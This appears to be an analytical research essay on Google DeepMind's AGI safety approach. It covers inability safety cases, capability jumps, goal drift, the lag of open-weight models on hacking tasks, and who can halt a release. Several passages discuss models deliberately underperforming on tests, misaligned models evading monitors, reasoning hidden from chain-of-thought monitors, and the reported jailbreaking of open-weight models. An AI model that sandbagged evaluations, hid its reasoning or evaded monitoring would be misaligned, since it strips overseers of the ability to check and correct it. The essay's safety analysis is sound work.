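Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They first read it independently and noted their concerns. They then used the Assurance 2.0 method, which breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence so that reviewers can look for reasons to doubt each step. They also developed their own scenarios in which a model might cause severe harm, and built counterarguments. They had little contact with Google DeepMind and worked mostly from public documents.

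The reviewers praised the clear central claim, the thoughtful tests and the decision to publish them. But they could not tell whether Google had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. They also could not tell whether the claim covered the language model alone or also the tools and long-term memory that people might add to it. This matters for continuity because new tools can suddenly make a model more capable.

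Barrett and colleagues' most direct criticism concerns how long the argument remains valid. In its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google treated a model below the alert threshold as evidence that models built before the next regular test would not reach the critical level either. They reply that Google is trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence is supposed to make the model safe, such as understanding its situation, which a good assistant needs to do. They want the safety case to state which observations would invalidate it.

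This criticism applies even if progress is perfectly smooth. An argument from inability will always fail eventually if developers are working to remove the inability, and continuity only makes it easier to predict when. Without a stated condition for withdrawing the argument, a company could keep using it for a model that has the ability.

Barrett and colleagues also dispute the first part of the argument, that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. They give two examples of ordinary software changes that did enormous damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, the damage came from privileged access to important systems and a failure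 of ordinary checks, without anyone hiding anything.

The strength of these examples depends on the definition of severe harm, which Phuong and colleagues did not give. The reviewers' definition includes a loss of more than $1 billion in a single incident. The CrowdStrike outage meets it, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone, but Knight Capital's loss does not. Neither event clearly reaches the much higher level of harm in the 2025 approach paper. Both events were also accidents, and a saboteur who wanted to do more damage might need more stealth to avoid being stopped. The examples are better evidence that access can matter as much as skill. A developer that tests only skill might miss a danger that appears when it gives the same model more permissions.

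The requirement for two abilities does offer some protection against jumps. If a model lacks both stealth and situational awareness, the argument still holds after a sudden gain in one of them. Once a model has one, a narrow jump in the other could defeat the argument. The 2026 framework responds by making the two abilities together a tracked level. A model that reaches this level can still be acceptable if Google's protections reduce the risk enough, or if Google judges the model very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies that would make those abilities dangerous. The second option relies on what the model is inclined to do rather than what it can do, which is much harder to test.

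Google's report on Argon similarly includes an alignment assessment, alongside its capability assessments, that looks for cheating and overreach. Its section on weapons considers whether the model recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them. An inability argument fails if this underperformance goes undetected, because a model that has gained an ability could then look exactly like one that has not.

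### What the paper postpones

Continuity also justifies leaving some dangers for later. Shah and colleagues limit the 2025 approach to abilities that models acquire through gradient descent, the standard training method, in which a program adjusts the model's weights in small steps to improve its score. Within that limit they cover agents, reasoning, new concepts that a model has learned and some forms of self-improvement, up to the level of Exceptional AGI. They postpone three main risks:

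- Goal drift is a change in an AI system's goals over time, so that a system that was aligned at first may not stay that way. Shah and colleagues place it among the more speculative risks, where they cannot yet foresee how the necessary capabilities would arise. The spread of AI agents that work for long periods makes that judgement debatable.
- An AI system that edits its own weights could change its abilities or its goals without going through the training that its developers oversee. The same general reason applies, and self-editing also falls outside the paper's focus on gradient descent.
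- New risks from superintelligence would come from abilities that nobody can yet describe, so researchers have little to design safeguards against.

The "next several scales" that the paper plans for are measured in inputs, not time. If several scales means three tenfold increases in effective compute, they would take three years if effective compute grew 10 times a year, eighteen months at 100 times and one year at 1,000 times. A problem that is three scales away when a research group starts work on it could arrive before the group finishes its second round of experiments.

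A developer that postpones a risk also needs a way to tell when to return to it. None of the framework's seven levels specifically covers goal drift or a model that edits its own weights, although Google says it keeps looking for other kinds of severe risk. The closest thing to a warning of superintelligence is the automation level, which a model reaches when it can do all the work of any Google team that researches AI capabilities, at about the same cost. By then, models could help with the postponed research, but they could also bring superintelligence closer. A developer would be safer if it chose an earlier warning sign for each postponed risk, such as a model successfully retraining a small copy of itself in a sealed test, and assigned a team to start work when that sign appears.

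## Two premises the paper states outside its list

Before setting out their five assumptions, Shah and colleagues review concrete risks and decide which to leave for later, relying on two further premises. First, they expect dangerous capabilities to arise in frontier models from centralised development, which today means a few large companies. Their plan against misuse depends on this premise. Second, they expect models to remain weak at learning new concepts during use and at long reasoning that they do not write down. Their decision to postpone goal drift depends on the expectation about learning.

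### Why blocking access needs centralised development

If people can get a capability elsewhere, a company that refuses requests, checks customers' identities or closes accounts protects its own reputation but few potential victims. Shah and colleagues accept this in their discussion of limitations, where they write that an adversary can switch to a less secure AI system if other developers do not adopt similar safeguards.

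Shah and colleagues also describe a case in which blocking access would fail altogether. It comes from Eric Drexler, who in 2019 pictured advanced AI as a large collection of specialised services instead of one all-purpose agent. A dangerous capability might then emerge from several components working together, each easy to reproduce even though the whole system is not. The paper gives no example, but a system for cyberattacks might combine a program that maps a network, a database of known flaws, a language model that writes attack code and a planner that decides what to try next. If a company trained the language model to refuse such work, an attacker could build a replacement without that training. Safeguards on any other single component would fail for the same reason.

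Mowshowitz counts centralised development as a sixth core assumption. He points out that it concerns who can build a system, not who can use it, although many of Google's measures also need centralised deployment, in which users reach the model only through its developer. He sees another assumption behind it, common to most discussions of AI safety, that safeguards are possible at a reasonable cost and that today's decisions will not change this.

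The difference between building and using a model matters because of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Training one close to the frontier still takes a large company, so the premise about development has held up fairly well. But a company that publishes a model's weights no longer controls who uses it. Blocking access therefore works only if the few developers who can build dangerous models also keep the weights private or find a way to leave the dangerous capabilities out.

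### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each open-weight model by finding when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

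Other measures of general ability give similar results. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months on METR's time horizons. Mozilla uses a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which implies that the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5).

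These figures may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that draws on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and the test's questions may end up in the training data. The leading companies also have unreleased models, so open models are further behind the most capable system than any of these comparisons show.

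The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* compared GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the index, and it scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

That ordering is not firmly established. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found that it matched a closed model six months older in general ability, but one only four months older in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a range of four to seven months for the same model. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate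 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking ability had narrowed. Its testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap was probably slightly smaller. The open models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, about $85 with the closed models it was compared to, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a somewhat weaker open model.

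### What a delay of several months is worth

Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor every user, ban anyone or withdraw the model, and users can undo much of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. AISI points out that the loss of these safeguards is permanent. Blocking access at the leading companies therefore delays misuse by about as long as the lag, and how much the delay helps depends on how defenders use it.

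The sixfold margin from Google's first framework allows a rough estimate of the total time available. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, an alarm set sixfold below a dangerous level goes off about nine months before Google's own models reach that level. An open-weight model that lags by three to seven months would reach it roughly 12 to 16 months after the alarm. This assumes that no other company is ahead of Google and that Google tells people about the alarm when it goes off.

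Claude Mythos Preview is the best test so far of what a delay can achieve. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. About five months later, GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help. Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks of safety work and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the published model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, and none of these techniques worked on Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so these results should be read with some caution. Still, AISI found something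 similar with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task and then did it when the testers asked again.

Finding a flaw is also only the first step in repairing it. Open-source developers often publish the code for a repair before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study that code to identify the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes researchers using GLM-5.3 to do this with Firefox. For six releases, the model turned published repairs into working attacks that needed a single click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. A head start of several months is little use to people whose software takes longer to update, and even a prompt repair briefly increases the danger.

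Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks the fear of them has been exaggerated. In early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he saw little public evidence of harm. He concluded that even if Mythos had leaked in April, the result would have been "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people named Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his earlier view but admits he is nervous about it. He adds that an attack succeeds only if several conditions are met. For example, the Firefox attack works only if the victim visits a website that the attacker has prepared.

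Lambert is right that a capable model does not lead directly to disaster. But the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are poor evidence about a leak in April, because by then defenders had had months to use Mythos to find flaws. If the delay worked, we would expect a fairly calm release.

A delay also helps most in cybersecurity, because a company can repair software within weeks. Society could not develop a vaccine, stockpile it and vaccinate a large population in the three to seven months before an open-weight model could help someone make a new pathogen. For biological weapons, the plan would have to rely much more on keeping the capability out of published models. Shah and colleagues say that removing a capability from a trained model "has so far remained elusive technically".

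The premise therefore holds for development but gives much less protection than it seems to, so more of the protection has to come from societal readiness, such as quick repairs to critical systems. The paper's measures against misalignment are less affected, because a company can still train and monitor its own models however many others exist, but it can't do this for a copy that somebody else has downloaded and altered.

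### How a model's goals could drift

Shah and colleagues consider two related ways an AI's goals could change during use. The more dramatic one is an ontological crisis, a term from a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc, in which an agent revises its picture of the world so thoroughly that the concepts in its goal no longer fit. Suppose a company trains an assistant to do what its user wants. After much reflection, the assistant comes to see a person as a collection of competing wishes, some of which the person would reject on further thought. "What the user wants" could now mean several different things, and the training didn't specify which one.

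The other way is in-context learning, which needs no philosophical discovery. A language model can learn a new task from examples or instructions in its prompt, without any change to its weights. With enough material and time to reason, a model's abilities and habits might change so much that people could no longer predict its behavior from its safety training.

Goal drift differs from goal misgeneralisation, which Shah and colleagues do address. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learned the wrong goal in training, or different goals for different inputs, and this shows up in an unfamiliar situation. Robust training can help with that, but it protects less against goal drift, which comes from what the model learns after training.

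### The reasons for postponing it, checked against 2026

Shah and colleagues thought that reasoning during use was much too weak in 2025 to cause an ontological crisis, partly because they expected AI to lag behind people at meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and in-context learning is one example. Cotra had identified meta-learning as a major bottleneck in a 2020 forecast. People can become competent at an unfamiliar job with fairly little experience. Training a model to do the same may require many long episodes in which it learns something new and gets feedback on its performance only later, which is expensive.

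This reason still has some force. A model with frozen weights keeps what it learns on the job only as long as that stays in its prompt or in saved notes. But researchers are trying to remove this limit. At the end of 2024, a team at Google described Titans, a design with a memory module that keeps adjusting its own weights as the model reads, and changes them most when the text is surprising. Like Google's inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a safety plan that relies on this limit will fail once developers remove it.

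The paper's second piece of evidence was the ARC-AGI benchmark, whose puzzles François Chollet designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and remembered facts are little help in doing this.

This evidence was already weak when the approach paper appeared in April 2025. Four months earlier, OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 percent on the original version, and 87.5 percent with far more computation. A harder version followed in March 2025, and by February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 77.1 percent on it. These puzzles test whether a model can infer a small rule in one sitting, which is a much smaller task than learning a profession. The third version, from March 2026, comes closer by putting the model into unfamiliar games without instructions. The leading models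 scored below 1 percent at its launch. That supported the premise at the time, but the history of the first two versions suggests that scores may soon rise.

The remaining reason concerns the transformer. A transformer processes all the words in its prompt in parallel, which makes it quick to train on many chips at once but prevents long chains of computation. Each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, so the number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers, however long the prompt is.

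Suppose a model with 100 layers has to apply a scrambling rule to a number 1,000 times, with each result going into the next round. If every round needs at least one layer and there is no shortcut, the model cannot finish in a single pass. But if it writes down the intermediate result after each pass, it can read that result back in and use all 100 layers again, so ten passes could be enough.

The limit therefore applies to reasoning that a model does not write down. It does little to support Shah and colleagues' conclusion that sufficiently powerful reasoning during use may require a significantly different architecture. Models that write out their reasoning have achieved a great deal with the existing architecture, as the mathematical results of 2026 show.

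The limit is more useful as a reason to expect that a monitor could see goal drift happening. If a model needs to write down long chains of thought, a change in its goals that came from such reasoning would probably leave traces in the text. This became less reassuring when the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. That finding is compatible with the limit, because many tasks that look sequential have shortcuts, and a more capable model may find more of them. For example, adding 1,000 numbers one at a time takes 999 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes ten rounds.

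### Whether goal drift can still wait

Goal drift no longer meets the condition that Shah and colleagues set for postponing work on a risk. There is now a fairly clear route to it through longer memory, learning during use and agents that work for weeks. Companies are pursuing all three because they would make AI more useful. Mowshowitz already suspected in 2025 that goal drift was closer than Shah and colleagues thought.

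A full ontological crisis is still speculative, and researchers could reasonably leave it until they know more. But smaller changes could also cause trouble. Suppose each day of work has a 1 percent chance of changing an agent's behaviour in a way that matters, independently of the other days. After 30 days, about 26 percent of such agents would have changed (1 − 0.99³⁰). Copies of an ordinary model share the same frozen weights, so a developer who tests one learns a good deal about the rest. If the copies instead learned from different users, they would gradually become different systems, and the results of a test before release would soon stop applying to any of them.

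Shah and colleagues expect many of their techniques to extend to goal drift, and they ask developers to keep watching how well AI systems learn during use. Monitoring is the easiest to extend because it checks what an agent is doing now, whatever it was like at release. A developer could also limit how long an agent keeps its memories, and oversee any part that updates its own weights as it would a model still in training. The most direct test would be to let an agent work for several weeks with its memory switched on, then repeat the alignment tests it passed at the start.

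## What the approach offers if capabilities jump

Shah and colleagues think that if AI went in a single step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that could replace all human work, a major unforeseen problem would very likely appear. They rely on such a jump not happening and have no separate contingency plan in case it does.

A developer can handle an occasional smaller surprise with a crash effort to build the missing safeguard, but Google DeepMind calls this "expensive and unsustainable as a general strategy". The less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margins have to be, and beyond some point no developer could maintain them.

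Crash efforts are also less likely to work if they overlap. Suppose each one takes three months and surprises arrive at random, once every two years on average. The chance that a second surprise arrives during a crash effort is then about 12 percent (1 − e^(−0.125)). At four surprises a year, it is 63 percent. Faster research could make surprises this frequent even if progress stayed just as continuous. If AI research ran ten times as fast and the same amount of research produced as many surprises as before, there would be five a year, and crash efforts would have to become much quicker to keep up.

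### A model far ahead of its forecast

Google might expect its next model to be a somewhat better programming assistant, but staff running benchmarks before any release could discover that it can run a whole research department. Google's safeguards would then suit only the weaker model it had expected.

| Measure | After the jump |
|---|---|
| Withholding release | Still works against misuse by outsiders |
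| Access limits | Still work if the controls existed before the first test |
| Security of the weights | Works up to the level already built |
| Monitoring | Still catches simple actions, but earlier test results no longer apply |
| Amplified oversight | May help, but nobody has tested it across so large a gap |
| Interpretability | Useful for an investigation, too immature to justify release |
| Inability argument | No longer valid |

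The inability argument fails first, because all its evidence comes from weaker models. Rohin Shah told 80,000 Hours that he is usually comfortable relying on tests of an earlier model as long as there is a safety buffer, but this jump would exceed the buffer. New tests would take time and might well show that the model is dangerous, so Google would need a different kind of safety case.

Shah and colleagues think a safety case based on understanding the model is still far off. Google could instead base one on its safeguards or the model's training, but most of the evidence for either would come from the weaker models it had studied before the jump.

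The existing protection of the weights keeps working, but it may be too weak for the new model. In its framework, Google recommends security levels based on a scale from the research organisation RAND: level 2+ for models that reach a critical level for misuse, level 3 once a model substantially accelerates AI research, and level 4 once a model can automate it. The model in this example would be close to needing level 4, which may involve isolating the weights and strengthening the security of whole data centres. A company could hardly do that in a week. Google can accept weaker security if, for example, it matches the protection of other models with similar capabilities, but after a large jump there might be no such models to compare with.

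Access limits are the quickest measure to tighten. Google could restrict the model to a few people and remove its tools and internet connection without first learning everything it can do. But the limits must be in place before the first test, because staff discover a jump by running the model, often with tools and plenty of computing power to draw out its abilities. Shah wants every AI agent to have its own identity and to request each permission separately, with a written reason. If agents use the permissions of the employees who start them, it is hard to restrict an agent without also restricting the employee.

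After a jump in capabilities, monitoring is most reliable where it requires the least intelligence. A system that records every action works the same way however capable the model is. But a monitor that has to judge whether a piece of research is honest may be much less capable than the model it monitors. A copy of the new model could be capable enough to judge the research, but it might also be misaligned.

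After a jump in capabilities, earlier tests provide much weaker evidence that a monitor works, even if it still does. Suppose that testers acting as a misaligned model made 300 harmful attempts and the monitors caught them all. Google could then be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of such attempts would succeed (3 ÷ 300). But that figure covers only attempts like the testers' own, and the new model might make cleverer ones. For tests of misuse safeguards, Shah and colleagues recommend giving the testers advantages such as full knowledge of the defences. Doing the same in tests for misalignment might leave enough margin for a small jump. After a large one, Google would have to repeat the tests with the new model as the attacker, and a misaligned model might deliberately perform worse than it could.

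Shah's median estimate is that monitoring a model's written reasoning will remain useful for about four years, and he says his team is already thinking about what to do afterwards. A jump in capabilities could shorten that period if it came from a design that no longer needed to write out long chains of thought. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), Shah and Anca Dragan wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a worrying fall in the transparency of its reasoning. They think developers can keep building more capable models if they design for transparency from the start.

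A company has little time to build this second line of defence after a jump, so it matters how much of it already exists. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, reported that Google DeepMind had a layered roadmap for containing its own AI agents if alignment fails, and that a significant part of it was in place or under way.

Amplified oversight has an advantage if capabilities jump, because the critic improves along with the system it criticises. However, a debate between two copies of the new model still depends on a human judge who has not improved. It may also be too late to correct the training. If the model improved sharply partway through, its later feedback came from judges prepared for a weaker system, and it may have been learning how to convince them.

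Google might be able to fix some of these problems by returning to an earlier copy of the model. Developers save copies at intervals during training, so a jump between two finished models may be a steep but gradual rise across the saved copies. Researchers could test the copies in order, find where oversight began to fail and resume training from before that point. This would not help if the new ability came from a technique that Google applied after training.

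Mature interpretability could be the most valuable measure, because researchers would not need to match the model's abilities to use it. Even immature tools might reveal warning signs, especially if the new model had the same basic design as the old one. Such signs could be reason enough to hold the model back, but finding none would not be enough to justify releasing it.

Withholding release requires only a decision, and it keeps the model away from outside users as long as nobody steals it. It does nothing about a misaligned model already at work inside the company. It also gives Google little time if rivals are close behind, and Shah and colleagues warn that one developer's restraint may not accomplish much if an incautious competitor races ahead. The value of waiting would therefore depend on what caused the jump. Google might have many months to work on safety if the cause was an idea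 nobody else had thought of, but only weeks if rivals could easily guess it.

### From systems that cannot take over to systems that can

Shah accepts that safety methods that work on AI systems too weak to take over must at some point also work on systems strong enough to do so. But he thinks the gap between those systems is much smaller than the gap between Gemini 3, Google's leading model of late 2025, and superintelligence.

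He is right if progress is gradual, because the last system that could not take over would closely resemble the first one that could, and researchers could learn a lot about the second by testing the first. After a jump, the two could be as different as the programming assistant and the research department in the example. Researchers might show that their training methods work well on the assistant and still learn little about how well they would work on its successor.

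The successor might also differ in its tendency to do harm. Shah expects abilities to improve fairly smoothly, but he told 80,000 Hours that this tendency could change considerably from one model to the next, because small changes late in training can have large effects. A safety case that relies on a model having little tendency to do harm therefore needs new tests for each model, even without a jump in ability. After a jump, the developer would have to run those tests on a system that may be much better at recognising when it is being tested.

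This is a particular problem for robust training. A weak model has never had a realistic chance of taking control, so its good behaviour in artificial cases is weak evidence of what a much stronger successor would do if it had such a chance.

### Sudden gains after release

A jump could also happen outside the company. Suppose hobbyists discover a way to combine prompts and tools that makes models already in public use far better at long tasks. The models' weights have not changed, so no new training run prompts the developer to test them again. Anyone can use the method as soon as somebody posts it online.

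Some users may know about the method well before the developer does, because there are far more users than testers. Suppose that each person who experiments with a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the method in a given month. A team of 100 testers would have about a 0.1 percent chance of finding it, while about ten of a million users would find it. Those users don't have to tell the company, and anyone who plans to misuse the method has a good reason not to.

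The inability argument would fail even though the model is unchanged. Google tries to prevent this by testing models with tools and extra computing power, so that the results also cover systems people are likely to build later. For models that have reached a tracked or critical level, Google may also consider the chance of later capability gains when it assesses the remaining risk. But the framework requires a full assessment only for new models and certain new versions. If someone finds a better way to use an old model, Google can revise its assessment, but no fixed rule determines when it must.

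Filters outside the model are probably the fastest defence. Shah told 80,000 Hours that changing the model itself is slow, because Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, from following instructions to speaking many languages, and improving one can damage another. A filter is easier to update and can target particular requests. It would work well against a method that depends on an unusual prompt, but less well against a better way of dividing tasks into steps, which might look like ordinary use. The developer might then have to restrict whole subjects, such as advanced cybersecurity, to users whose identity it has checked.

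Weight security would still matter, but it does not restrict people who already have permission to use the model. The developer can no longer withhold release, though it can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. That would be a drastic step if hospitals or businesses depended on the model. To keep this option, the developer would need to arrange in advance for customers to switch to an older model, and then check that the new method did not work on that model too.

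A jump that comes from a new way of using an existing model is in one respect easier to handle than a jump during training, because the developer's evidence about the model's goals comes from the same model and still has some value. But that evidence may cover only short tasks, and a model that behaves well for an hour might behave differently when a new method lets it work alone for a week. Monitoring would have to cover the longer tasks before anyone could rely on the earlier results.

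None of these controls would apply to open-weight models that people have already downloaded. If the method also worked on those models, protection would depend on how quickly society could prepare.

### The dispute over contingency plans

Mowshowitz agrees that a developer should mostly plan for gradual progress, but he wants Google to plan for a sudden jump as well. As he sees it, the current plan is to press a big red alarm button. He thinks Google needs strong commitments in advance about who can press it, when they must do so and what happens next, because there would be little time to decide and a lot of pressure not to press it. He accepts that a plan for such an unlikely event cannot be as detailed as the rest of the approach.

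Shah told 80,000 Hours that his safety team advises the company and has no veto. If he thought a launch would be unsafe, he would tell Dragan, his manager, who could recommend against it to more senior staff. If Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, disagreed, Pichai's decision would stand. Shah does not want a veto, because he thinks it would put the safety team in an adversarial role within the company. He sees his job as giving the people in charge the information they need to decide well.

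This arrangement is reasonable for an ordinary release, where the safety team has weeks of test results to present. After a jump in capabilities, the team might have only a few alarming benchmark scores and no agreement on what they mean. Executives would have to decide whether to stop work on the company's most valuable model yet, on the advice of a team that could not yet show it was dangerous.

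A reader on the forum LessWrong made the related objection that the paper does not estimate how likely amplified oversight is to fail, or explain what Google DeepMind would do if it failed. The reader also asked whether it would by then be too late for the world to aim for a pause in AI development. Without answers, the reader could not see how society should decide whether to let the company go ahead.

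Shah replied that he almost never calls the paper a plan, because people in AI safety use the word in an unusually demanding sense. He argued that nobody outside the field expects a plan to include the odds that it will fail. His example was the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which he guessed had no long section on what to do if disagreement paralysed the United Nations.

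The reader checked and found that Shah was right, but answered that everyone knew the world would go back to a nuclear arms race if the Baruch Plan failed. It is much less obvious what Google DeepMind would do if amplified oversight failed. The reader has the stronger argument, because the missing information matters whether or not the paper counts as a plan.

Shah has also defended the lack of a detailed roadmap. He thinks a roadmap is useful for a project of up to about ten person-years of research but not for a very large and novel one, and he notes that startup founders are not usually advised to write one either. This is a good reason not to plan every future experiment, but a weaker reason not to decide who would be in charge during an emergency, because that decision takes a few meetings rather than years of research.

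### Looking three months to five years ahead

Shah forecasts problems and prepares for them only so far ahead. Speaking for himself, he told 80,000 Hours that his team often looks three months to five years ahead, depending on the subject. If the team found itself unprepared for a problem in that period, he said, the response would be "possibly slowing down, or pausing development, or talking to governments".

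Shah does not think anyone can identify every problem between now and superintelligence, and says it would be "sheer hubris" to claim otherwise. One of his examples comes from anthropics, the study of how people should reason from the fact that they exist as particular observers. Even a perfectly aligned AI system might reach different conclusions from a person who has the same evidence, so people may need to think carefully before they let AI systems do this research for them. Shah would rather deal with such questions when they become relevant.

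That approach suits problems that become visible before they become dangerous. If capabilities jumped, the danger would come first, and the developer would learn that it was unprepared only after the model existed. Slowing the next training run would still help, but the developer would also need to know what to do with the model it already had.

Shah distrusts the binding commitments Mowshowitz wants. When the host asked what Google DeepMind was committing to, Shah preferred to talk about what it planned to do. Safety research changes quickly, and a promise that seems wise today may prove harmful. A few years ago, for example, many researchers wanted to add more writing about AI alignment to the training data to make models better at alignment research, but many now want to filter it out. Shah also doubts that promises restrain companies. Anthropic wrote strong commitments into the first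 version of its safety policy and later dropped most of that language.

He would rather have outside auditors who know a company well and can judge what it does in practice. Auditors could also make an alarm more credible, because they do not share a company's interest in continuing. But they would need access to unreleased models. If an auditor first sees a model shortly before its release, staff may already have been using it for months.

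The training data example is persuasive for technical rules, but rules about who makes a decision, and how quickly, go out of date much more slowly. Google doesn't need to predict what the next model will be able to do to name the people who may halt a training run or shut down internal use, and to require them to consult an outside auditor before work resumes. A company could still break such a rule, as Shah expects, but its staff would at least know whom to contact.

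### What Google has promised

Google DeepMind came closest to promising a pause in the first version of its safety framework, published in May 2024, before the approach paper. If a model reached a warning threshold before the right protections were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold, or adopt additional protocols such as more precise tests. Because it could choose the additional protocols instead, even this version did not guarantee a pause.

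Neither the approach paper nor the September 2025 framework commits Google DeepMind to stopping training after a jump in capabilities. In the framework, Google described its levels for misalignment as exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

The April 2026 version has firmer rules about release. If a model has reached a tracked or critical level, Google may release it only after the responsible body inside the company judges the remaining risk acceptable. For the levels on AI research and misalignment, the same condition applies to high-risk internal use. But Google can keep developing such a model as long as it considers the security adequate. In the earlier example, Google would have to hold back the research-department model until it had an acceptable safety case, but could keep training the model in the meantime.

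Google also aims to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. This is close to what Shah has in mind when he mentions talking to governments, though Google describes it as an aim rather than a duty. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the company does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree, so Mowshowitz's question about the alarm button still has no full public answer.

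Senior figures at Google DeepMind have since shown some interest in slowing down. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed releasing frontier models more slowly without completely halting research. 凤凰网 reports that Shane Legg considered this worth exploring but said that people still had to discuss how to carry it out. Demis Hassabis wrote that the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Hassabis had stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

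These statements were personal and do not bind Google. Slower releases would give outsiders more time to prepare, but under the proposal Google's own staff could keep working with a model whose capabilities had jumped.
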